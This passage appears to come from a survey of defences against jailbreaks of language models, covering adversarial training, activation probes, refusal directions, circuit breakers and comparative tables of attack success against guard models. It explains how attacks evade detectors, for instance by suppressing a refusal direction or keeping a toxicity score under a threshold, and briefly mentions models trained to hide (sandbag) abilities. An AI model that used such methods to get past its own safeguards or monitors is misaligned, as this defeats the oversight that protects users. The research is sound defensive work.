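Attack success fell by about 47% on average. As with R2D2, the training worked much better against random tokens than against fluent text, and TAP remained highly effective with the unfamiliar tool. Shi and colleagues thought Gemini 2.5's greater general ability had probably made it more vulnerable to fluent attacks, which would have hidden some of the training's benefit.

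Testing only with old attacks would have given a misleadingly good result. The success rate of 1,799 prompts built to attack Gemini 2.0 fell from 92% to 18% on the new model. Google also reported no noticeable loss of general ability, and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models in a public ranking based on users' preferences. This is encouraging, since the academic experiments with smaller models often found large losses. But it doesn't show that training against jailbreaks would be equally harmless. A model that ignores instructions in an email can still help its user with any subject, whereas a model that learns to refuse jailbreaks may also refuse harmless questions on the same subjects.

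### Whether larger models are easier to protect

A larger model is not necessarily harder to jailbreak. Mazeika and colleagues compared models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and found no link between size and robustness within a model family. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reached the same conclusion for seven models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, and found that the ranking of models changed depending on how success was measured.

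Model size makes more difference once adversarial training begins. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained models ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation because each example took more work to process. They were also often better at resisting kinds of attack they had not been trained on.

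Howe and colleagues then asked how much computation an attacker would need to keep a 2% success rate as the defender trained for longer. At every model size they studied, the attacker could maintain that rate while increasing computation more slowly than the defender. Suppose the defender uses four times as much computation and the attacker needs only twice as much to keep up. An attacker who also used four times as much would then succeed more often. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so a large enough model might eventually take more computation to attack than to defend.

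That prediction extends the trend well beyond the models in the study. Most of the experiments also used classifiers for tasks such as spam detection, where an attack succeeds by changing a single label. A jailbreak has to obtain a useful answer, and an attacker can use a language model to try new arguments or stories as well as to search for suffixes. The results are therefore better evidence about how much compute repeated token searches need than about whether jailbreakers or developers will have the advantage in the long term.

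### Protection that travels with the weights

Adversarial training needs no extra component at run time, so operators don't pay for a second model to check every message, and users don't wait for the check to finish. The protection also stays in the weights when someone downloads them. This makes the lower success rate of prefilling in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests particularly relevant to open-weight models.

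However, an operator can't adjust the trained model as easily as a guard's threshold. Dékány and colleagues partly addressed this by scaling the effect of the training, which they had stored in an adapter, a small set of weights added to the original ones. Multiplying the adapter's weights by a constant between 0.5 and 1 gave good protection with little loss of usefulness, while higher values led to more over-refusal. This still gives one setting for the whole model, whereas a guard can apply different thresholds to different subjects.

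Responding to a new attack is also harder when the defence is part of the model. Anthropic trained a new classifier after Amazon's report about Fable 5. With adversarial training, a developer would have to retrain the model itself and check again that it had not become worse at unrelated tasks. Some gaps in the training are predictable. Xu and colleagues attribute the success of multi-turn attacks partly to safety training data that consists mostly of short, single-turn exchanges. CHASE also trained its model on single prompts.

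Sheshadri and colleagues cite research that may explain why further training can undo the protection. Fine-tuning seems mostly to suppress harmful abilities and leave the underlying knowledge in place, so an attacker with the weights doesn't have to teach it to the model from scratch. If the developer releases the protection as a separate adapter, the attacker can restore the original model without any training by multiplying the adapter by zero.

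## Representation analysis: reading the model's internal activations

Adversarial training changes how a model answers, but the answers alone don't show whether the model has learned to recognise harm or only the surface features of attacks. Representation analysis works on the model's internal activations between the prompt and the answer. Some methods read these activations and flag suspicious patterns, while others change them, either as the model runs or by retraining it.

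### Activations and directions

For every token, a language model keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation, which each layer reads and updates. A list of 4,096 numbers can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Texts that differ in some respect, such as their language, often have activations in different regions of this space, and the direction from one region to the other represents that difference. To score a new text, a researcher measures how far its activation lies along that direction.

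Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction by subtracting one average from another:

r = (mean activation for harmful requests) − (mean activation for harmless requests)

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" (Arditi et al., 2024) used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to calculate a candidate direction at every layer, for each of the template tokens that follow the user's message. It then selected the candidate that had the most effect on refusal and the least on other behaviour. The paper tested 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In all of them, removing this one direction from the activations largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list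 the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

The direction also helps explain why gibberish suffixes work. On a small Qwen model, Arditi and colleagues compared 128 harmful requests with and without a suffix found by automated search. The suffix lowered activation along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while a random suffix of the same length left it high. The parts of the model that normally attend to the harmful request attended to the suffix instead. The experiment tested only one suffix on one model, and the researchers left open whether the direction represents refusal itself or something like "harm" or "danger".

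Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent harmfulness and refusal as different signals. Harmfulness was clearest at the last token of the user's request, and refusal at the last template marker before the answer. To separate the two, they added a question to harmless requests, such as whether the prompt could cause harm. The model normally answered "No", and still did when they strengthened the refusal direction, but strengthening the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly". They also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact, so a detector that reads harmfulness can catch a harmful prompt that the model is about to answer. Their detector, Latent Guard, matched or outperformed Llama Guard 3 across several kinds of jailbreak.

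Other work has found that refusal has more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by gradient descent instead of comparing averages. They found several that affect refusal independently, and cone-shaped regions in which every direction controls it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of crime, of requests beyond the model's abilities and of questions too vague to answer. The directions clearly differed, yet strengthening any of them had almost the same effect on how often the model refused. The choice of direction mainly changed how it refused, for instance whether it cited a policy or asked for more detail. With the safety direction removed, the model still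 refused about 30% to 50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

A single direction is therefore convenient for controlling refusal but does not fully describe it, so a detector built on one direction may miss a jailbreak that acts on another.

### Linear probes

A linear probe learns its direction from labelled examples. For the activation aₜ at token t, it calculates a score and turns the score into a probability:

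zₜ = w · aₜ + b

pₜ = σ(zₜ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−zₜ))

The vector w has one weight for each number in the activation, and b shifts the score up or down. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, 1.5 and 0.5, with weights of 2 and −1 and a shift of −1. The score would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 82%. Training adjusts w and b to reduce binary cross-entropy, the same penalty that guard models use.

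*Constitutional Classifiers++* applies such a probe to every token while a Claude model writes its answer. The probe must decide token by token, but its training labels cover whole exchanges, which causes two problems. First, one odd token can produce a high score and stop a harmless answer. Second, a harmful answer may begin with the same words as a harmless one, so ordinary training would push the probe towards giving that harmless opening a 50% probability of being harmful.

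Anthropic's researchers dealt with isolated spikes by averaging the scores over a window of 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is about −1.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 20%. The high-scoring token alone would give more than 99.9%. In use, the system replaces the window with a running average that favours recent tokens, because it then has to store only one number.

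To deal with shared openings, the researchers gave more weight in the loss to tokens that the probe scores as suspicious:

L = Σ vₜ × BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where vₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

Here y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, the sum in vₜ runs over all the tokens s, and τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. The paper sets τ to 1. If a harmful answer then has an averaged score of −3 in its opening and 2 later on, the opening gets only 0.7% of the weight, so scoring it as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss. In a harmless answer, the same rule puts nearly all the weight on the most confident false alarm, which suits a service where one flag is enough to stop an answer.

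Probes need very little computation because the model has already produced the activations. A probe that reads 4,096 numbers at each of 46 layers does one multiplication and one addition per number, or about 377,000 operations per token (2 × 46 × 4,096). A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The researchers tested probes on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges in which people who had not contributed to the training data tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against a probe that read every layer. This probe did better than a small guard model and almost as well as one three times larger, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes that read fewer layers or were trained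 without the averaging or the weighted loss did worse.

However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the guard models did. The test also counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged the answer at any point, even after the user had seen something useful, so the true attack success rate may be higher. The attackers had also written their prompts before this probe existed.

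### Concepts and gradients

*JBShield* (2025) looks for two concepts in a model's activations. The "toxic concept" is the difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts, and the "jailbreak concept" is the difference between jailbreaks and the plain harmful requests inside them. It reports that jailbreaks still activate the toxic concept, but that the jailbreak concept can override its effect on the answer.

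The detector therefore flags a prompt only if

toxic score ≥ θ₁ and jailbreak score ≥ θ₂

where θ₁ and θ₂ are thresholds set on a small number of example prompts. A harmless role-play game might activate the jailbreak concept, but without the toxic concept it passes. A plain request for help with a crime activates only the toxic concept, and the detector leaves it to the model to refuse. Each concept has its own layer, chosen because the two groups of prompts differ most there. The jailbreak concept is also specific to one kind of attack, so the defender has to know in advance which kinds to expect.

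*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) detects unsafe prompts using the model's gradients. It pairs the prompt with a compliant reply and calculates how the model's weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. For unsafe prompts, the changes follow a similar pattern in certain "safety-critical" weights, whatever the prompt's wording. The detector compares a new prompt's pattern with that of known unsafe prompts and flags the prompt if the two are close enough. With Llama 2 as the protected model, and no further training, GradSafe outperformed the original Llama Guard on two test sets, one of real user prompts and one of harmless questions that sound dangerous. It needs an extra backward pass through the model for every prompt, so it takes far more compute than a linear probe.

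*AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) measures the refusal direction at every layer and adds the outputs of small non-linear classifiers, which can pick up patterns that no single direction captures. A set of 50 shallow decision trees then classifies the prompt using these signals. On Gemma 3 12B, AlignTree cut the attack success rate from 36% to 10% for PAIR, from 24% to 10% for requests for malicious code, and only from 50% to 40% for prompts telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. The detector had trained on other examples of PAIR but on neither of the other two attack types. It refused none of the ordinary questions in four harmless test sets, though few of those questions could easily be mistaken for harmful ones.

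### Following a prompt from layer to layer

Several detectors from 2026 use changes in activations across the model's layers. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compare a new prompt with a fixed collection of reference prompts. At each layer, they rank the reference prompts by closeness to the new prompt and record the ranks of the nearest harmless ones. A harmless prompt stays near other harmless prompts throughout, while a jailbreak tends to start near harmful requests and drift towards harmless ones in later layers, as the model moves from recognising the subject to answering. The method learns normal paths from harmless prompts and flags prompts with unusual paths, so it needs no examples of jailbreaks.

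This makes the method a kind of anomaly detection, applied to activations rather than text. On Llama 2 7B it caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts. It flagged only 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake. A 5% false positive rate is about 50 times the refusal rate that Anthropic allowed its probe on WildChat, and the two figures come from different collections of harmless prompts. The reported detection rates are therefore weak evidence of which method is better.

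Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, also use differences between layers to intervene. They break down the activations of many prompts into a few recurring patterns and train a classifier for each layer to tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts. For each new prompt, the model skips the layers with the strongest signs of a jailbreak. This blocked 78% of jailbreaks and left the model's behaviour intact on 94% of harmless prompts, though disrupting the other 6% would be too much for most services. They ran the experiment on a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training, so that the model's own refusals would not inflate the result.

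### Changing activations while the model runs

A defence can add a refusal direction to the activations of every prompt, but Joad and colleagues found that this increases refusals of harmless requests along with harmful ones. Intervening only when there is some sign of an attack makes more sense. JBShield's second component does this by strengthening the toxic concept in prompts that the detector has flagged.

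Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, limit unusual activations instead. They studied more than 30,000 prompts on Vicuna 7B and found that jailbreaks push activations out of the region where harmful requests normally lie, especially in the early and middle layers. Their defence replaces each number x in an activation with

x′ = α × tanh(β × (x − μ)) + μ

where μ is the average for that layer. With suitable values of α and β, numbers near the average hardly change, while extreme ones can never end up further than α from it. An automated search chooses the layers and settings. The defence stopped over 98% of jailbreaks on average and reduced general performance by less than 2%.

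Gao and colleagues also concluded that a straight boundary cannot separate harmful from harmless activations in most layers, and that earlier studies had missed this because they used about 100 prompts. Their evidence comes mostly from two-dimensional maps of the activations, where two groups can overlap even if a straight boundary easily separates them in the original space of several thousand dimensions. Linear probes rely on such a boundary, so their high accuracy on familiar data suggests that one often exists.

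### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers build the intervention into the model's weights. They aim to make the model unable to continue a harmful answer once an attack has made it start one. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* describes training on two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, mostly without the requests that led to them, so that the model's existing refusals don't interfere. The other contains ordinary conversations, harmless questions that sound dangerous and, for models that already refuse well, examples of correct refusals.

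Let h₀(x) be the original model's activations for a text x, and h(x) those of the model in training. For a harmful text xₛ and an ordinary text xᵣ, training minimises

L = cₛ × max(0, cos(h₀(xₛ), h(xₛ))) + cᵣ × ‖h₀(xᵣ) − h(xᵣ)‖

The first term measures how closely the new activations for harmful text point in the same direction as the old ones. The cosine is 1 if the directions match and 0 if they are at right angles, at which point training stops pushing them further apart. The second term is the distance between the old and new activations for ordinary text, which should stay small. At the start, cₛ has its full value and cᵣ is zero, but by the end the two coefficients are equal. Training therefore focuses first on disrupting the processing of harmful text, then increasingly on preserving the processing of ordinary text.

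The original evaluation used requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful tasks. The researchers used a classifier to judge the answers and checked its judgements by hand. The table shows the share of requests for which the model gave harmful help. The embedding attack requires access to the model's weights.

| Attack | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B, R2D2 | Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers |
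|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | 77.4% | 14.2% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 0% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| TAP, prompts written for another model | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embedding attack | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |

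R2D2 was slightly better against GCG, the attack used in its training. Circuit breakers did much better against fluent prompts and prefilling, although their training included no attacks. Adding them lowered Llama 3's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, only from 8.05 to 8.00, but raised its refusals of harmless WildChat requests from 2.2% to 6.2%.

Protection was strongest for the kinds of harm in the training data. Training on a single broad category, such as illegal activities, gave more protection against other categories than training on a single narrow one, such as cybercrime. The method therefore requires examples of the harms to prevent, but not advance knowledge of the attacks. All of these tests used single prompts, so they give no evidence about multi-turn attacks.

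The same paper compared this retraining with probes that read the activations of each answer and stop it at the first token they classify as harmful. The probes were set to about the same over-refusal rate as the circuit breakers. On Llama 3, the average attack success rate over five of the conditions in the table was 32.6% without a defence, 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural-network probe, and 3.1% with circuit breakers. The attacks were not designed to evade the probes, so these results probably overstate how well the probes work.

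Later tests showed that the embedding results were too optimistic. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few changes to the original embedding attack and reached a 100% success rate on the circuit-breaker models. This matters for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can run such an attack, but it is less relevant to hosted models, whose users can send only text.

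*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports a more favourable result in a different setting, using models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. With an ordinary password lock, one fixed change to the activations recovered 99% of the hidden ability. When the researchers rebuilt the lock with circuit breakers, the same change recovered none of it, and even fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. They attribute this to the trained weights disrupting the activations again at every step, which undoes any fixed change made earlier in the model. The paper does not claim that circuit breakers resist attacks fitted to each prompt, and cites Schwinn's work as evidence that such attacks break them.

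### Whether probes learn harm or style

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of training examples, which may not be harmfulness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using the last token's activation in the last layer. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the training datasets, but only 0% to 43% on harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, which were not used in training. The probes classified most of these requests as harmless, though most probes still classified harmless prompts well.

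Three further experiments showed what the probes had learned. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases usually scored above 95% on the familiar data, so telling those datasets apart doesn't require understanding harm. The researchers then had GPT-4o make harmful requests harmless but keep their structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o reworded the same harmless requests, the probes classified at least 83% correctly. Finally, the probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as one about killing a Python process.

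These results are strong evidence that high accuracy on a single dataset doesn't prove a probe works, but weaker evidence that activations contain no usable signal of harm. The harmful training examples were mainly questions, whereas the harmless ones were mostly instructions, as are the requests in HarmBench and AdvBench. A probe could do well on such training data by telling questions from instructions, much as R2D2 learned to refuse commands. Any classifier, including a guard model that reads only text, can learn such a shortcut if its training data makes one possible.

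Better training data should make vocabulary a less useful shortcut for probes. Anthropic's training set includes harmful and harmless exchanges on the same subjects, so vocabulary alone is a poor guide. The probes in the circuit-breaker study were trained on harmful answers, without jailbreak prompts, and still cut the success of several attacks by more than half. The position at which a probe reads the activations may also matter, since Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness is clearest at the end of the user's request. None of this fully answers the objection. Anthropic tested its probe only on weapons-related requests, and the probe raised extra false alarms on harmless science, as one would expect if it still relied partly on vocabulary.

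### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker who knows what a detector measures can look for prompts that jailbreak the model while keeping the measurement normal. The paper that introduced JBShield reported that GCG attacks never succeeded against it on Llama 3 8B, even when the search tried to weaken the toxic concept. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) repeated the test with a stronger search. Its attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations, and 53.4% in the most successful. The attack succeeded up to 30.7% of the time against the full defence, which also changes the activations.

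The successful prompts still activated the jailbreak concept but kept the toxic score below its threshold. JBShield flags a prompt only when it detects both concepts, so the low toxic score was enough to prevent a flag. Recalibrating the detector with 10 to 50 examples did not help, so the weakness was in the rule.

Derya and Sunar noticed that these prompts also left an unusual pattern in the refusal direction, unlike that of either harmless or plainly harmful requests. They built a new detector, Representation Trajectory Verification, around this. It measures the refusal direction at several layers and token positions to produce a fingerprint f of 15 numbers, and calculates how far the fingerprint is from normal ones:

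D(f) = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here μ is the average normal fingerprint, and Σ describes how much each of the 15 numbers usually varies and how they vary together. A small deviation in a number that is normally stable can count for more than a large deviation in one that varies widely. If two numbers usually rise together, a prompt that raises only one of them also stands out.

The new detector ranked an attack from the JBShield test as more suspicious than a normal prompt 99% of the time. Derya and Sunar then attacked their own defence with full knowledge of it. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. They argue that the attacker's goals conflict, because a jailbreak has to suppress the refusal direction while evading the detector requires the fingerprint to look normal. This is a good reason to expect some robustness. But the original JBShield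 paper also reported success against an attack aimed at its own method, and a stronger search overturned that result. Independent researchers still need to test the 7% figure.

Other detectors have failed in similar tests. Zhang and colleagues attacked HiddenDetect, which measures how closely a prompt's activations match a refusal direction at selected layers. When its threshold was set to flag 5% of harmless prompts, attacks both evaded detection and obtained harmful help 78% of the time on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna. Their own detector, which follows neighbours across layers, still caught 85% of adaptive attacks on Vicuna. They list GradSafe among the methods that don't withstand such attacks. Derya and Sunar cite earlier work in which attacks evaded detectors that read thousands of activations at once, so reading more activations doesn't protect a detector by itself.

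All of these attackers had the model's weights and the detector, so they could calculate how each change to a prompt would affect both. A user of a hosted chatbot has neither, so although they can try many prompts and see which get through, they have much less information to guide the search. The tests therefore show how a detector might fail in the worst case, and a company that relies on one has good reason to keep its details and scores from users.

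### Who can use these methods

Reading or changing activations requires access to the model's internals, so only its developer or someone else who holds the weights can use these defences. A business that rents a model through an online interface depends on whatever defences its provider has installed. It could run a second, open-weight model on each prompt and read that model's activations, but it would have to pay for the extra model, as it would for a separate guard model. It would also lose the method's main advantage, which is seeing how the protected model itself interpreted the text.

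A detector is also tied to one model. A direction found in Llama 3 has no meaning in Qwen, and the detector must at least be recalibrated for a new version of the same model. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, give this as a reason to prefer a separate multilingual classifier to methods such as JBShield and GradSafe. They add that a model's internal patterns may change with the language of the prompt, especially for languages with little training data, so a detector calibrated in English may not work for all of a service's users.

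A person who downloads a model can run it without a probe, but can't leave out circuit breakers because they are part of the weights. A probe is more useful to a company that hosts models and lets customers fine-tune them. Zhao and colleagues found that training a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on its internal harmfulness signal, so the host could still detect those requests after a customer had trained the model to stop refusing them.

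## Which attacks each family stops

Developers usually test a new defence on attacks and models of their own choosing, so success rates from separate papers don't reliably show which defence stops more attacks. Two studies ran several defences against the same attacks, which makes the results easier to compare. They cover anomaly detection and behavioural moderation well but provide little evidence about representation analysis.

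### Five attacks on Vicuna

Luo and Han used 100 harmful goals and five attacks on Vicuna 7B. They counted a goal as reached if any answer within the attack's query budget gave harmful help, according to a classifier from HarmBench. The attacks were:

- DSN, which adds a suffix found by automated search
- refusal suppression, a template from 2023 with rules about how the model may word its answer
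- Adaptive, which joins a readable template to a suffix found by search
- SequentialBreak, a template that presents the harmful request as one of several tasks
- ReNeLLM, in which a language model rewords the request and places it inside a harmless-looking task

The table gives the share of goals each attack reached. Because the budgets differ, the figures are best compared within a column.

| Defence | What it reads | DSN | Refusal suppression | Adaptive | SequentialBreak | ReNeLLM |
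|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts allowed | | 15 | 5 | 15 | 36 | 80 |
| None | | 93% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Perplexity filter | Prompt | 1% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Prompt Guard | Prompt | 60% | 0% | 0% | 57% | 94% |
| WildGuard | Prompt | 3% | 2% | 0% | 23% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Prompt | 18% | 17% | 18% | 26% | 62% |
| WildGuard | Prompt and answer | 14% | 9% | 24% | 65% | 38% |
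| Llama Guard | Prompt and answer | 13% | 4% | 6% | 97% | 39% |
| GuardReasoner | Prompt and answer | 14% | 6% | 12% | 90% | 42% |

The perplexity filter almost eliminated DSN and did nothing against the other four attacks. ReNeLLM's success rate rose from 91% to 94% with the filter, but this must come from variation between runs, since a filter can only block prompts. The filter missed Adaptive, even though that attack contains a suffix found by search, probably because the readable template around the suffix lowered the average perplexity enough for the prompt to pass. A windowed filter might have caught it, but Luo and Han had dropped theirs before the attack tests because it ranked too low on preserving the quality of ordinary answers.

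Prompt Guard had almost the opposite strengths. It stopped refusal suppression and Adaptive completely but left DSN at 60%, and it gave no protection against ReNeLLM. WildGuard did well against all the attacks except ReNeLLM when it read only the prompt.

Reading the answer as well as the prompt helped against ReNeLLM, where WildGuard's figure fell from 60% to 38%. A reworded request can look milder than the answer it produces. Against SequentialBreak, the same change raised the figure from 23% to 65%, perhaps because the harmful passage is only part of a long answer to several tasks and is easier to overlook. Resending the prompt also helps the attacker, because the model writes a new answer each time and one of these may get past a guard that judges answers. A guard that reads only the prompt should give the same verdict every time. With Llama Guard in place, SequentialBreak reached 35%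 of goals when the attacker tried each of its three templates once, and 97% after 12 rounds.

gpt-oss-safeguard failed in a different way. DSN, refusal suppression and Adaptive each succeeded on 17% or 18% of goals against it, although they disguise the request differently. This suggests that the guard classified some of the goals as acceptable however they were worded. A change to its written policy might fix that, but ReNeLLM's 62% is more likely due to its disguise.

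The pattern was similar on GPT-3.5. The perplexity filter left DSN at 2% and Prompt Guard left it at 71%, while both left ReNeLLM at 96%.

### Nine attacks and the guard pass rate

In their survey of guard systems, Wang and colleagues tested nine attacks on Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. They also reported guard pass rates.

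The table shows results for Llama 3. The first column of figures is the attack success rate without a guard, and the others are guard pass rates. In these tests, WildGuard and GuardReasoner read only the prompt. GradSafe uses the protected model's gradients.

| Attack | How it works | Success, no guard | Perplexity filter | Prompt Guard | WildGuard | GuardReasoner | GradSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
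| Public jailbreaks | Handwritten templates | 8% | 100% | 0% | 3% | 1% | 60% |
| GCG | Search for a gibberish suffix | 13% | 62% | 8% | 2% | 0% | 77% |
| AutoDAN | Search for a readable prompt | 2% | 100% | 42% | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | A language model varies handwritten templates | 49% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 58% |
| TAP | A language model writes and revises prompts | 13% | 100% | 94% | 6% | 7% | 58% |
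| DrAttack | Splits the request into parts within one prompt | 10% | 100% | 94% | 50% | 36% | 42% |
| MultiJail | Requests in Bengali | 4% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 35% | 92% |
| ActorAttack | Multi-turn, with messages fixed in advance | 23% | 100% | 100% | 76% | 74% | 86% |
| X-Teaming | Multi-turn, with messages revised during the attack | 91% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 96% | 99% |

The perplexity filter flagged only GCG prompts. It let through 62% of them on Llama 3 but only 4% on Vicuna, where GCG's success rate fell from 89% to 3%. The pass rates differ because Wang and colleagues ran the GCG search separately against each model, which produced different suffixes.

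Prompt Guard missed every Bengali request, but only 4% of them got fully harmful answers from Llama 3, compared with 25% from Vicuna. A guard that worked in Bengali would therefore have prevented far more of these answers on Vicuna than on Llama 3.

Nearly every guard failed against X-Teaming, in which several language models plan a conversation and revise it as they go. With a guard in place, the attack succeeded between 64% and 97% of the time on Llama 3, and at least 90% of the time on Vicuna. Gradient Cuff, the detector that measures how steeply a model's tendency to refuse changes, reduced the attack's success rate to 64% on Llama 3 but only to 93% on Vicuna.

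X-Teaming's success rate on Llama 3 was still 95% or 96% when Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner also read the model's answers. These versions of the guards did somewhat better against ActorAttack, and GuardReasoner cut that attack's success rate from 23% to 11%. The difference may be largely because X-Teaming can change its messages after a guard blocks one, while ActorAttack sent every guard the same messages.

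Some defences depend more than others on the model they protect. WildGuard's pass rates on prompts differed by no more than three percentage points between the two target models. GradSafe passed 4% of AutoDAN prompts on Llama 3 and all of them on Vicuna, where it flagged almost nothing from any attack. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Vicuna's weaker safety training. Detectors like GradSafe rely on a model's internal response to harmful requests, so they work poorly when that response is weak.

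SmoothLLM, which takes a vote over altered copies of the prompt, has a misleading average in the study because of one attack. It came last on Llama 3, with an average attack success rate of 30%, compared with 24% for no guard. The success rate of ActorAttack rose from 23% to 89% with SmoothLLM, which accounts for the whole difference. Without that attack, the averages are 23% with SmoothLLM and 24% with no guard. A similar jump on Vicuna suggests that the method had a problem handling these conversations, rather than that it generally helps attackers.

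### Fluency, fixed strings and visible intent

Most of these results depend on how fluent the attack is, whether it uses fixed strings and how visible its harmful intent is. A perplexity filter flags only text that isn't fluent. Prompt Guard flags text that resembles known attacks, so it does best when an attacker reuses a familiar template. WildGuard and GuardReasoner work only if they recognise the harmful request.

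DSN and GCG leave the request in plain words beside the gibberish, so guards that check content catch them as well as perplexity filters do. Refusal suppression is fluent, so the perplexity filter misses it, but its wording is familiar and the request is visible. ReNeLLM writes new, fluent text that partly hides the request. Of Luo and Han's five attacks, it was the hardest to catch for most guards that check only the prompt.

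Labels such as "template" and "optimised" only roughly indicate these properties. AutoDAN is an optimisation-based attack, but it searches for readable text, and the perplexity filter let through all of its prompts on both models. Adaptive combines a template with an optimised suffix. In Luo and Han's tests the template mattered more, since Prompt Guard stopped the attack and the perplexity filter didn't.

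"LLM-written" is also too broad a category to predict which attacks Prompt Guard will stop. A language model writes the prompts in both LLM-Fuzzer and TAP, yet Prompt Guard let through none of LLM-Fuzzer's prompts and 94% of TAP's. LLM-Fuzzer, unlike TAP, starts from handwritten jailbreaks and varies them, so its prompts probably keep features that Prompt Guard learned to recognise.

Whether intent is visible also depends on the guard. The intent of the Bengali requests is plain to anyone who reads the language, but WildGuard missed 80% of them and GuardReasoner 35%. The perplexity filter flagged none, which is surprising because text in less common languages often has high perplexity. The filter may have missed them because its scoring model, Llama 2, splits Bengali script into many small tokens that are each easy to predict.

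Some differences between the studies have other causes. Prompt Guard missed 8% of GCG prompts in one study and left DSN with a 60% success rate in the other, although both attacks use suffixes. Luo and Han used Prompt Guard 2, while Wang and colleagues used the original. An attacker with 15 attempts can also get past a guard that misses only some suffixes, and a pass rate for single prompts does not measure this.

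An attack's fluency also partly explains whether adversarial training stops it. R2D2, which trains a model on gibberish suffixes, stopped most token-search attacks but few prompts that a language model had revised. Its success depends on how closely an attack resembles the training attacks, and fluency is only one part of that resemblance.

### Hidden states and circuit breakers

Xu and colleagues provide a better test of representation analysis. They ran 13 attacks against five defences on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The defences included circuit breakers and Hidden State Guard, which runs a separate 7-billion-parameter model on the prompt and classifies that model's hidden states.

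The table gives the relative reduction in attack success, first for Mistral and then for Llama 3. A reduction of 50% could mean a fall from 80% to 40% or from 10% to 5%.

| Attack | Llama Guard | Hidden State Guard | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive (template with suffix) | 99% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 90% / 90% |
| PAIR (LLM-written) | 25% / 0% | 96% / 97% | 47% / 76% |
| ReNeLLM (LLM-written) | 59% / 27% | 99% / 100% | 69% / 61% |
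| DrAttack (request split into parts) | 56% / 67% | 100% / 100% | 23% / 97% |
| MultiJail (other languages) | 87% / 72% | 20% / 49% | 86% / 78% |
| ActorBreaker (multi-turn) | 21% / 52% | 32% / 46% | 63% / 24% |

Hidden State Guard stopped nearly all the fluent English attacks sent as single prompts, including those Llama Guard mostly missed. This suggests that hidden states can reveal an attack even when its wording looks harmless. But Llama Guard was one of the weaker guards in Wang and colleagues' tests, where WildGuard and GuardReasoner caught more than 90% of TAP prompts. The table therefore doesn't show that reading hidden states generally works better than reading text.

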